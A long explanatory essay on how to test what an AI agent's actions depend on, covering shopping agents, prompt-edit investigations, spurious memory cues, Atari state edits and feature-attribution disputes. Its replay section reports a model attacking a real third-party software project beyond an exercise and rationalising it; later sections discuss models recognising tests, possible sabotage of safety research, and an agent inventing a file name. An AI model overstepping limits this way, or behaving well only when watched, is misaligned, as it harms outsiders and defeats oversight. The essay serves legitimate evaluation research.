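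In another experiment, a second language model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the agent, without inventing features. Allouah and colleagues ran 200 trials before the rewrite and 200 after, using the same shuffled positions so that layout differences couldn't affect the comparison. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 points, depending on the agent, but didn't change significantly in three-quarters of the cases. In the most striking case, a phone cover gained 23.6 points. Since the rewrite changed many words at once, the experiment can't show which changes affected the agent's choices.

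All of these agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may have quite different preferences. Even a small update can change them. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from preferring the bottom row to preferring the top row. A result about "Gemini" or "GPT" therefore applies only to the version tested, and the tester has to repeat the test after every update.

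### Telling the agent to ignore something

A tester can also change an agent's instructions, since they are part of what it reads. Allouah and colleagues told agents not to rely on a product's position, but this barely helped, and products at the top of the page kept their advantage.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a plain list of product data and no pictures, to see whether the position effect came from how the models process images. The models still preferred certain places in the list, and telling them to ignore position again made little difference. Telling them to prioritise price made them much more sensitive to price and less influenced by "Overall Pick", but some of the position effect remained.

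Cherep and colleagues had more success with the added sentences. They gave six models a short description of the customer. When it said the customer didn't trust expert recommendations, the effect of the added sentence nearly vanished. When it said the customer valued them highly, the agents chose the recommended product almost every time, and price and rating hardly mattered any more.

Perhaps a recommendation is easier to discount because it is a statement the model can identify and set aside, whereas position isn't written on the page. Neither study tested this explanation. Together, they suggest that an instruction to ignore a feature needs its own test, in which the feature changes while the instruction stays in place, because an agent may keep choosing from the top row even after agreeing to ignore position.

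### Starting from an odd answer

The shopping studies began with a list of suspected cues, whereas Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, began with unexplained behaviour and looked for its cause. Their system, CHIVE, takes tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each from the model under study. A second model reads the responses, picks out something unexpected, proposes causes and tests them, usually with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, CHIVE collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge then decides how well the experiments support the explanation.

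In one case, somebody had asked Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, to explain animation code that contained a function called randomNum. The function took two numbers, max and min, multiplied a random fraction by max, rounded down and added min. With a max of 10 and a min of 2, this gives a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9, and made a mistake about the range in 26 of 30 responses.

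The programmer had given the inputs names that wrongly suggest a range, though in most code such names would be a good guide. When the investigating model renamed them `a` and `b` and left the arithmetic alone, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses. The names `upper` and `lower` also produced the mistake, while `multiplier` and `offset` suppressed it. So Gemma's answer depended on the names instead of the arithmetic, as it should have. The names are the same sort of cue as the dashboard light that comes on with the brakes.

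In another case, an agent using tools invented a file name instead of reporting that the file was missing. The cause was a rule in its instructions to respond with "NO other text". Without the rule, the agent reported that the file was missing.

Karvonen and colleagues used only the change in the behaviour's rate to decide whether a claim was true, because an explanation can sound convincing and still be partly wrong. They counted the claim that an edit mattered as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it changed the rate by 15 points or less, and they left out everything in between. Each rate came from 30 responses, so a difference of 10 or 15 points can easily be luck, and "false" therefore means there was no large effect.

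They also filtered out two sorts of misleading result. The first came from edits that changed several things at once, the textual version of a fat-hand intervention. The second was behaviour that changes for no apparent reason whenever the wording does. For example, a small change to a request for a story might change the heroine's name from Sarah to Anna. The edit caused the change, but a tester would learn little from it. Language models produce many such effects, and a tester who tries enough edits will find some.

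A full investigation cost one or two dollars, so running thousands is feasible. Predicting an edit's outcome without running it would cost even less, and Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that read a network's internal activity improve such predictions. They gave a language model the conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with access to any of the three tools tested. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour but almost never connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered. Like the saliency maps of Atari agents, these tools can suggest what to test, but researchers still have to run the tests.

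### A misleading tag in memory

Many agents keep examples of past work and consult them on new tasks. These examples can contain spurious cues. An agent that sorts incident reports might have examples in which every report containing the word "Urgent!" was marked high priority, when they were actually given that priority because the incidents blocked users.

Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, built a small version of this problem. They gave a Llama model with about three billion parameters a memory of six film reviews, each with its verdict, and put the tag "[!]" on every positive review. Then they showed it a new one. In one condition, the new review was negative but carried the tag. In the other, it was positive and had no tag. A model that goes by the tag will tend to get both wrong. (They also ran the reverse, with the tag on the negative reviews.)

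Using both conditions distinguishes a model that relies on the tag from one that calls every review positive. Both models will get the tagged negative review wrong, but only the model that relies on the tag will also get the untagged positive review wrong.

Tran and colleagues measured whether the new review had pushed the network's activations, just before it answered, towards the wrong verdict, rather than scoring the answers. Given one case in which the memory had misled the model and one in which it hadn't, their score ranked the two correctly 92 per cent of the time when the tag was kept and 97 per cent when it was removed. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and a score based on the model's confidence in its answer was right 50 and 68 per cent of the time.

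They found that the model was about as confident when it was misled as when it was right, and concluded that answers alone can't reveal a false memory. The finding is a good reason not to rely on confidence, but the conclusion is too strong for present purposes. A tester who has placed the tag and knows the right verdict can count how often the answer follows the tag, without access to the network's internals. The internal measure could help before an agent acts, or when nobody knows the right answer. But it measures a shift in the model's state, and actions are better evidence for a claim about actions.

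Tran and colleagues also varied the number of examples in memory. In one set of maths problems, the remembered examples always paired a word such as "younger" with addition, but the new problem needed subtraction. The model was more likely to add when it had more examples. So the strength of a spurious cue can depend on how many past examples an agent looks up, and a test with two examples may miss a problem that appears with twenty.

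### Replaying an incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against misuse were turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried unsuccessfully to attack a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise.

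The model had described its targets as simulated in its reasoning, so it may have attacked because it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. If so, it should stop when it learns that the maintainer is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident with different facts.

Järviniemi and colleagues made their changes in a summary. An agent on a long task eventually runs out of room in its context, so the software around it has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. Facts added there look to the model like things it found out earlier. The researchers took the transcript at the moment when Mythos 5 was about to act against the project, produced a summary and added up to 16 facts stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and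 that the model was on the real internet.

They tested nine levels, from no added facts to all 16 in steps of two, with 25 runs at each level. They chose the facts at random but kept each set consistent. Each run then continued for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access wrote all the replies from the outside world, so nothing the model did could reach anyone.

The added facts had no visible effect on what the model did. With all 16 in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparations for a further attack as well as attempts. Järviniemi and colleagues then kept the 16 facts and added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model continued in 3 of 25 runs.

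So the explicit prohibition made a large difference, and the facts about the victim made no detectable difference. The experiment didn't test the prohibition without the 16 facts, so it's unknown whether it would have worked alone. The model still attacked three times in 25 runs, which is a poor result for such a plain instruction. But the prohibition was a line in the model's own summary, and the model might have given it more weight if it had come from the user or the developer, as instructions about what is allowed normally do.

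The same facts did change the model's answers to direct questions. Järviniemi and colleagues asked separate copies about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. Once about four facts had been added, most answers were that attacking would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when the model resumed the task from the same summary, it attacked. Interviewing the agent would therefore have given false reassurance about how it would behave.

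This rules out the explanation that Mythos 5 carried on for lack of information. It doesn't quite rule out that the model believed its targets were simulated, because a model may not believe the edited text it reads. In some runs, the model had read that the maintainer was real but argued against it. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it gave some very bad reasons for doubt, such as that the system date was 2026, which was the correct year. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found pointed towards a simulation. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had favoured whatever conclusions let the model finish its task, but they describe their evidence for that as indirect.

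The model's original summary contained words like "persona" and "sim", which wrongly implied that real people were simulated. In the replay, Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these with neutral words in every condition, including the one with no added facts. That was sensible for testing the effect of the facts, but it means the experiment can't show how much the original words contributed to the attack in July.

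Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran its own replays, in which it edited the model's notes to warn that its actions could harm real people. When the warning came before the attack had begun, the share of runs in which the model started one fell from 83 to 13 per cent. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2 per cent of runs, and explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers raised this only to 5 per cent.

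The timing may reconcile the two results. Järviniemi and colleagues added their facts when the model had a plan and was about to carry it out, which is closer to Anthropic's second case. They also found that as Mythos 5 got further into the task, it became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated, although it had found no evidence for that. Anthropic's explanation is momentum, meaning that the model's own progress notes lead it to treat its approach as already approved. But the wording also differed, since Anthropic warned of harm and the AISI team mostly supplied facts. To separate the effects of timing and wording, somebody would have to give the same warning at several points in the same transcript. In any long task, an edit made at only one point can make a fact look decisive or irrelevant, depending on the point chosen.

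Other models did better from the same starting points, though few did well. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models in Anthropic's replay started the attack in 0 to 13 per cent of runs, compared with 83 per cent for Mythos 5. In the AISI replay, ten models continued the attack in 42 per cent of runs overall. Several said that the attack would harm a real person and then continued it, but for some of them this gap between words and actions nearly disappeared when they were asked instead whether the maintainer was real. Testers therefore also have to choose the wording of their questions in advance.

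A replay also covers only one chain of events, so Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 other simulated exercises, each with a clearly stated target. Mythos 5 attempted to attack an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, while the other six models did so in 8 per cent or fewer. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never did so and never continued the attack in the replay, but it was more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that somebody was testing its conduct.

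## Judging whether a changed world is realistic

Opus 5.5 was right to be suspicious, because someone was testing it. But an agent that notices something odd about its world may react to that, and the tester then learns little about how the changed fact affects the agent's actions.

A network can go wrong in this way without any warning, because it produces an output for every input, however strange. Training shapes its outputs only on inputs that resemble the training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a simple example. Someone trains a language model to label single words as positive or negative, then measures how much a word matters by replacing it with a blank token. Every changed input is then the same blank token, which never occurred in those training examples. The model's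 answer to it therefore depends mostly on the network's starting weights and on training settings that have nothing to do with the words. Another model, trained on the same words from different random starting weights, might answer differently, and the same word would then seem more or less important.

Hase and colleagues accept that, for a given trained model, removing the word changed the output. It is a mistake to take this result as describing what the model learned from its data. Someone testing an agent can make the same mistake. The edit changed the action, but perhaps any equally strange edit would have too.

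### What changes along with the pixels

Atrey and colleagues divide changes to an agent's image into three kinds.

| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept under test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for a person to notice |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes unintentionally | Teleporting the player to a new position |

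A distorted image is one that the game's own drawing code wouldn't produce from the current state. Most saliency maps rely on distortions, such as blurring a patch of the screen. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes how distortions can mislead, with the example of an image classifier that tends to answer "dog" whenever a picture contains many random black pixels. If a tester blacks out parts of a dog picture, the classifier will still answer "dog", so the missing parts will seem irrelevant.

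Whether a change preserves the meaning depends on the claim under test. Reflecting a Breakout screen keeps the tunnel but moves it from the left to the right, so the change preserves the meaning only if the claim doesn't depend on the tunnel's side. Teleporting the player in Amidar is a fat-hand change if the claim is about the player's position alone, because it also changes the player's distance from every enemy.

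### One variable or all its companions

Changing even a single number can produce an impossible world. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider a model with three inputs, the third of which is always the product of the other two, like the width, height and area of a rectangle. If the width is 2 and the height is 3, the area is 6. If only the width is changed to 4, the inputs describe a rectangle that can't exist, and the model was never trained on one.

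Raising the area to 12 as well would fix this, but if the output then changed, the tester wouldn't know whether the model was using the width or the area. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between changing only the width and changing both a catch-22.

A realistic change can fail to show what an action depends on, as with the café owner from earlier, who may go by her barometer or by the sky. An ordinary intervention turns the needle to high and leaves the rain clouds where they are. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes this as a small miracle, a local break in the laws that normally determine the needle's position. The paper formalises an alternative in which all the laws still hold and any difference has to come from different background conditions. In that case, if the needle had been high, the air pressure would have been high and the sky clear. The owner would then leave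 her tables outside whether she goes by the needle or by the sky, so the realistic version doesn't show which one she uses.

Backtracking suits other questions, such as what kind of day would have led to a high needle. *Transporting the Past* (2026) likewise says that interventions suit questions about hypothetical manipulations, but notes that they may not express the alternative history someone has in mind.

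A tester can often avoid both problems by breaking only the link under test. In Pong, that is the link between the ball and the opponent's paddle. The paddle should otherwise work as usual, so that the screen is unusual only in the way the tester wants to study.

### States that no agent could reach

Witty and colleagues classify states by how an agent could reach them. On-policy states are the ones the agent encounters when it follows its own policy from the normal start. Off-policy states are ones it doesn't encounter, but some other policy could reach from the same start. Unreachable states are valid under the rules of the environment, but no policy can reach them. Formally, an agent "encounters" a state if its probability of reaching that state is above some small threshold. A screen of random pixels belongs to none of these groups, because the game's rules don't describe what would happen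 next.

A gridworld, a board of squares on which an agent moves towards a goal, illustrates the difference. The agent always starts on the same square and can move right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The squares along its usual route are on-policy, and those it could have visited by choosing other moves are off-policy. Since every move takes it one column to the right and at most one row up or down, it can never reach the upper left or lower left corner, and a wall blocks it from a third area. But an agent placed in the upper left corner could walk to the goal, so that corner is a fair place to test it.

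Suppose this agent only keeps a table of the best move for every square it has visited. With enough exploration, it will act perfectly on every reachable square, though it cannot handle a new one. Only testing it on an unreachable square reveals this limitation. Unreachable states also help a tester who has no record of training, because the agent might have visited any off-policy state while learning.

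To try this on a real game, Witty and colleagues built a version of Amidar whose state they could edit. The board has five enemies and 88 line segments for the player to fill. They trained a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate, for about 50 million actions. They also kept copies of the agent from earlier in training, and trained two agents that began each training game with 30 or 50 random actions and three with smaller networks.

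They made five kinds of edit, all before play began. To check that the edited games weren't simply harder, they trained a separate comparison agent under each kind of edit. The right-hand column gives each comparison agent's reward as a share of the original agent's reward in the ordinary game.

| Edit | Comparison agent's reward |
|---|---|
| Add one vertical line segment | 94% |
| Move one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
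| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |
| Fill one to four line segments | 77% |
| Start the player in a random place, away from enemies | 90% |

The original agent did worst with filled segments and with random starting places. The tenfold loss mentioned earlier came after a single filled segment. In these games the agent mostly stood still and often died without completing any segment. The comparison agents earned 77 and 90 per cent of the ordinary reward under the same two kinds of edit, so the games were still quite playable.

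The 14 per cent for removing enemies is strange, because a board with fewer enemies ought to be safer. Perhaps that comparison agent failed to learn for some other reason. Either way, it is a poor baseline, so a low score from the original agent under that edit would be hard to interpret.

Witty and colleagues also created off-policy states by letting the agent take over halfway through a game played by a person or another agent, or after it had taken 10 or 20 random actions. The agent did better in these states than in the unreachable ones, where its games were shorter and its estimates of future reward were less accurate. In the ordinary game, those estimates were sometimes slightly too high and sometimes slightly too low. In the off-policy and unreachable states they were always too high, and the conditions with the largest overestimates also had the lowest rewards.

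Varied experience helped more than anything else. The agent trained with 50 random opening actions earned almost twice as much as the original under all five edits, and did better in every other condition too. When an enemy had moved, it came close to the agent trained for exactly that situation. Longer training, by contrast, slightly reduced performance on the edited boards. These results fit an agent that had learned a route from one fixed starting point in a game where nothing happens by chance. (This was a 2018 network playing one game, so the size of the losses says little about agents in general.)

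The agent may have failed because it uses filled segments as a cue, or because the whole board was unfamiliar. The researchers compared the activity in the network's last layer on edited boards with its activity on training states. The edits that did the most harm produced the activity furthest from anything in training, which suggests that unfamiliarity was at least part of the problem. The agent's actions did depend on the filled segment, but nearly any equally unfamiliar change might have affected them too.

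### The dispute over realism

Some researchers would count a changed state as realistic only if the agent is likely to encounter it. In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) describe an agent that needs either a red or a blue key to open a door. If someone asks why the agent didn't go to the door, one answer is that it would have gone if it had been holding the red key. But if the agent always goes for the blue key, that answer misrepresents how it behaves. Their method searches for changed states that the agent can reach in a few steps, by actions it would probably choose, and in which it reliably takes the action being asked about.

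*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly recommends changed states that are close to real data and respect the causal constraints between features. Such rules also help testers focus their limited time on failures that could happen in use, since a failure that never happens there does no harm. Although Witty and colleagues are interested in unreachable states, they advise choosing edits based on the variation expected where the agent will work.

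The opposing argument is that a strict rule against unfamiliar states can forbid a necessary test. If a cue and the proper feature always appeared together in the training environment, only an unfamiliar state can show which one the agent's actions depend on. Gajcin and Dusparic themselves deliberately chose highly novel states in their earlier work, ReCCoVER.

The two positions conflict less than they seem, because they serve different purposes. Someone who wants to know how to get a different decision from an agent needs a reachable state, while someone looking for hidden faults needs a state that separates the cue from the proper feature. Also, "unreachable" refers to the environment in which the agent trained. A robot that always started on the left of the kitchen can't have reached some positions in training, but its new owner may put it down on the right.

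A test of spurious reliance needs a new combination, and everything else should stay as familiar as possible. In Pong, the frozen opponent meets this standard fairly well, but the invisible opponent doesn't.

### The same quarrel over feature attribution

Researchers who explain the predictions of ordinary models have argued about this for years. Many of them use Shapley values, which come from a method for dividing a payoff among the players of a game. Here the players are the model's input features. The method reveals the features one at a time, records how much each changes the model's expected output, and averages those changes over every possible order. Calculating an expected output requires filling in the features not yet revealed, and researchers disagree about which values to use.

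The conditional method fills in values that usually occur with the revealed ones. The interventional method draws values from the whole dataset, regardless of the revealed ones, which can produce impossible combinations. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional method with a small example. A model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, but its output is x₁. In the data, the inputs are always equal, and both are 0 half the time and 1 the other half.

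Take the case where both are 1. Before anything is revealed, the expected output is 1/2. With the conditional method, revealing x₂ first raises this to 1, because x₁ must then be 1 too. If x₁ comes first, the expected output is already 1 and x₂ adds nothing. The average over the two orders gives x₂ a value of

½ × (1 − ½) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ¼.

So x₂ gets credit although the model never uses it. The interventional method gives it zero, since revealing x₂ then implies nothing about x₁.

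Chen, Janizek and colleagues argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right method depends on the question. They trained a model on loan records to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by both methods. They then replaced up to ten features with their average values, in order of rank. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk far more, because it picked out the features the model used. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Here the conditional ranking found more of the 40, because a useful gene got credit even if the model had relied on a correlated one.

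Testing what an agent's actions depend on means asking about the model, so this argument favours breaking the correlations. But the objection to impossible inputs still applies. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) shows that explanations based on such inputs are often incorrect and can hide a model's dependence on sensitive features. Developers can also hide this dependence deliberately. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial inputs that a popular explanation method generates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

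The dispute is still open. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts the view of Janzing and colleagues with that of Aas, Jullum and Løland, who object that, in risk management, the interventional method can give implausibly large credit to highly correlated features. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that intervenes on features but restricts the calculation to realistic inputs. This can work for features that usually go together. If they always go together, as x₁ and x₂ do in the example, the compromise cannot help because no realistic input separates them.

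People's preferences are a poor guide to whether a changed world is realistic. In a study of analysts reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the version the analysts rated clearest treats every missing feature as independent of the others, which makes impossible combinations even more common.

### Checks on a changed world

The easiest check is to write down the rules that the edited world must obey and test automatically whether it obeys them. For example, objects mustn't overlap, totals must add up, and a file mustn't contain a date later than the day someone supposedly read it. The tester allows one exception to these rules, for the link under test.

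The task must also remain possible in the changed world. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator in which 66 numbers describe each situation, far too many to check by hand. They therefore counted a failure only if a second policy, trained independently and very reliable, completed the same task. In random situations, the second policy failed 2.5 per cent of the time in the driving simulator and never in two simpler environments. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023) instead starts the agent in states taken from another agent's successful run, which guarantees that success was possible from there.

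In tests for spurious reliance, the second policy may have learned the same shortcut as the first. If so, both will fail, and the tester will mistake a real finding for an impossible task and discard it. A person or a hand-written program with access to the true state is a safer reference.

Human raters can spot smudges, missing shadows and duplicated objects, as they did for Olson and colleagues' generated Atari screens. They are less useful for judging what is normal for the agent. An image can look real to a person and still be unlike anything in the agent's training. People may also find something odd in a screen that the agent has encountered many times.

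Measuring how far an edited input is from real data helps a tester judge whether it is realistic. The tester can compare the input with the nearest training examples, either directly or, as Witty and colleagues did, through the network's internal activity. Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, suggest using existing measures of a model's uncertainty. One of these, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network many times with random parts switched off. If the outputs vary widely, the input is probably unlike the data the network was trained on.

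Both ways of measuring distance can mislead. A comparison of pixels will hardly register a missing Pong ball. A large distance in the agent's internal activity doesn't prove that an edit is unrealistic, because changing a feature the agent relies on should alter that activity. Comparing the edit with others of the same size that shouldn't matter to the agent is more informative.

An edit that should change nothing is probably the most useful check, because it measures the effect of the editing itself. Suppose an image editor adds a red cloth to 100 kitchen scenes and the robot's first movement changes in 30. The tester then has the editor redraw the same area of the table exactly as it was. If the movement changes in 25 of those scenes, traces left by the editor explain most of the result. If it changes in two, the cloth is the more likely cause.

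The tester can sometimes also rebuild a few of the edited scenes with real objects, as the Gemini Robotics Team did with its Veo scenes. This removes any doubt about whether the image is realistic, though the scene can still be unfamiliar to the robot.

Hase and colleagues instead made the strange inputs familiar by including them in training. They gave the model a second copy of each example with most of the words removed and the same correct label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six text datasets but made the models much more robust to missing words. However, the method produces a new model that may have learned to use different features, so testing it may not show what an already finished agent depends on.

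### When the agent recognises a test

For a language-model agent, a world can be logically consistent and still look staged. A file may contain exactly the evidence the agent needs, or a user's messages may not read like a real person's. Test awareness, also called evaluation awareness, is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently as a result. This resembles the trick with the discriminating models, where good behaviour on test inputs concealed bad behaviour on real ones, but it can happen without anyone planning it.

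The UK AI Security Institute measures realism by asking models to tell test runs from real ones. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. They started from Petri, open-source software from Anthropic in which one language model plays the user and makes up the results of another model's tool calls. Petri's simulations often had suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake replies, so the researchers studied the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sends to its model. They then built a simulation that had the same tools and managed context in a similar way.

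To check the result, the researchers collected records of their colleagues' everyday work with Claude Code. They had a language model summarise each task, then ran the same tasks again in the simulation. This was in effect an edit that should change nothing, because the real and simulated runs covered the same kind of work. Any difference that a model could detect between them had to come from the simulated surroundings.

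The researchers then tested recognition in two ways. In one, a model received a real run and a simulated run, in random order, and had to pick the one more likely to be a test. In the other, they loaded a single run into the model's context, as though the model had just finished it, and asked whether the run had been a test.

On everyday tasks, the Claude models did little better than guessing. The best of them, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, picked the simulated run 62 per cent of the time, and most scored below 50. A score far below 50 would also be a bad sign, because a model that is reliably wrong can tell the two apart. The comparison was imperfect because all the real runs came from Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated runs of its own. Differences in writing style could have raised or lowered the scores.

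The sabotage scenarios remained recognisable, and models often pointed out that these tasks were more sensitive and had higher stakes than the everyday ones. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish awareness that comes from the environment, such as a fake-looking tool reply, from awareness that comes from the task. Better simulation can reduce awareness that comes from the environment, but awareness that comes from the task may be unavoidable, because an honest description of a dangerous task will look like something a tester would write. A test that arouses this suspicion still represents real use fairly well if the same task would arouse the same suspicion there.

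A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility otherwise, so the researchers also searched the runs for unprompted remarks about being tested. With reasoning switched on, such remarks appeared in 36.3 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 17.1 per cent for the early Opus 4.5. These figures are minimums, since a model may suspect a test without writing that down. The count for GPT-5 was zero, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

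Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested. This would be stronger evidence if the scenarios had passed for real work, because a model might behave well only when it suspects somebody is watching. The models date from 2025, and the researchers expect more capable ones to recognise tests more easily. Developers keep improving the simulations in response, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added further measures against test awareness.

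A counterfactual test compares an agent's actions in two versions of a world. If both versions look equally staged, suspicion can't by itself explain a difference in the actions, although it could still hide one by making the agent behave well in both. The greater danger is an edit that makes one version look more staged than the other. Järviniemi and colleagues, for example, added 16 facts to Mythos 5's summary emphasizing that a stranger was real, and a reader might wonder why anyone would insist on it. An edit like that could change both what the agent knows and how much it suspects a test, which makes it a fat-hand intervention. A tester can check for this by showing each version to separate copies of the model and asking whether it comes from a test. If the edited version gets more "yes" answers, the tester should reword the edit and repeat the check before comparing actions.

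## Measuring how much the action depends on the variable

Once both versions of the world pass these checks, the tester runs the agent in each and compares what it does. The size of the difference depends on what the tester records, which could be the agent's next action, the probabilities behind that action, its final choice or its score.

### What to record

The next action is the easiest to interpret, because nothing else has happened between the edit and the response. The tester counts how often the action changes. It's obvious whether two actions are the same in a game with six buttons, but with a language-model agent the tester needs a rule to decide. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, ran hospital agents five times on each task, with identical inputs, and compared the orders they sent to a records system. One agent, a small Llama model, placed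 orders in 43 tasks. Its orders differed between runs in all 43 when the comparison included the destination and every field, and in 28 when it included only the clinical content, such as the test or the dose.

Many policies compute a probability for every action, and a tester who can read these gets a finer measure. The total variation distance between two sets of probabilities, P and Q, is half the sum of their differences:

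TV(P, Q) = ½ × [|P(a₁) − Q(a₁)| + |P(a₂) − Q(a₂)| + …].

The total variation distance between the agent's action probabilities before and after the change, P and Q, is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. Suppose a Pong agent moves up, stays put or moves down with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. After the tester moves the opponent's paddle, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2. "Up" is still the most likely action, so a tester who recorded only the most likely action would have missed the change.

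The final choice, such as the product in the basket, is often what the user cares about, but it includes the effects of everything that happened after the edit. The return, the total reward over a run, is even less directly tied to the decision and can hide a dependence completely. Déletang and colleagues describe two agents in a room with a key and a door that is sometimes open. One picks up the key only if the door is closed, and the other always picks it up. Both reach the reward behind the door, so their success rates don't show that the door affects only the first agent's decision to pick up the key. Likewise, in 22 of the 43 hospital tasks, the benchmark gave all five runs the same failing mark even though the orders differed.

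An average can also hide large differences between cases. Déletang and colleagues trained another agent in a square room where the reward was always in the southern part. It succeeded with probability 0.986 when they put the reward in the south, 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north, for an average of about 0.61.

Return can also exaggerate a dependence. Suppose an agent must take 100 steps along a lava field, and an edit raises its chance of stepping into the lava from zero to 1 per cent at each step. The total variation distance is only 0.01 per step, but the chance of completing all 100 steps falls from 100 per cent to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Return can even change while the agent's moves stay the same, as when a Pong opponent is stuck in one place and misses more balls.

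### The pill and the floor

Déletang and colleagues measured how much agents' actions depended on two competing cues in a T-shaped maze, the type of floor and the position of a reward pill. The floor was either grass or sand, and the pill was at the left or right end of the crossbar. They trained agent A only in mazes where one type of floor always went with a pill on the left and the other with a pill on the right. They trained agent B on all four combinations of floor and pill position.

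In mazes that matched A's training, the agents behaved similarly. When the pill was on the left, both went left with probability 0.996. When it was on the right, A went right with probability 0.987 and B with probability 0.996.

The researchers then broke the link. They started with one of the two matching mazes, chosen at random, and decided at random whether to move the pill to the other end. The agent ran until it reached an end, and they recorded which one. They tested the floor in the same way, by changing it at random. These are the probabilities of going left, estimated from 1,000 runs:

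| What the experimenters set | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Pill on the right | 0.527 | 0.004 |
| Floor that went with "left" | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Floor that went with "right" | 0.013 | 0.503 |

The effect of each variable is the difference between its two rows. Agent A was following the floor, since changing the floor shifted its choice by 0.983 and moving the pill shifted it by only 0.009. Agent B was following the pill. Its choice shifted by 0.992 when the pill moved and by 0.012 when the floor changed.

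(The paper's floor labels appear to be swapped somewhere. According to its text, A trained with sand when the pill was on the left, but in its table of results A goes left on grass. The sizes of the effects are the same either way.)

To get the pill's effect, Déletang and colleagues used the adjustment formula. With T for the end the agent reached, R for the location of the pill and F for the floor, it is

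P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ P(T = left | F = f, R = left) × P(F = f),

where the sum runs over both kinds of floor. For each floor, we take how often the agent goes left when the pill is on the left, and weight it by how common that floor is overall. The ordinary conditional probability, P(T = left | R = left), uses the same terms but weights them by how common each floor is when the pill is on the left. In the matching mazes, that weight is 1 for one floor and 0 for the other, so the second floor drops out.

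An agent that only follows the floor always goes left on the "left" floor and never on the other. If both floors are equally common, the formula gives 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½ with the pill on the left. It also gives ½ with the pill on the right, so the pill has no effect. For an agent that only follows the pill, the formula gives 1 with the pill on the left and 0 with the pill on the right.

The formula still can't be applied reliably to a purely observational record. It uses the agent's rate of going left when the pill is on the left and the floor is the "right" kind, and the matching mazes never contain that combination. The estimation method used here starts from even odds, so without any data it would fill the gap with ½. The estimated chance of going left would then be about 1 × ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾ with the pill on the left and ¼ with it on the right. Both agents would appear to depend on the pill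 by ½ and on the floor by ½, even though they behave completely differently, because those numbers would come from the assumption about the missing mazes.

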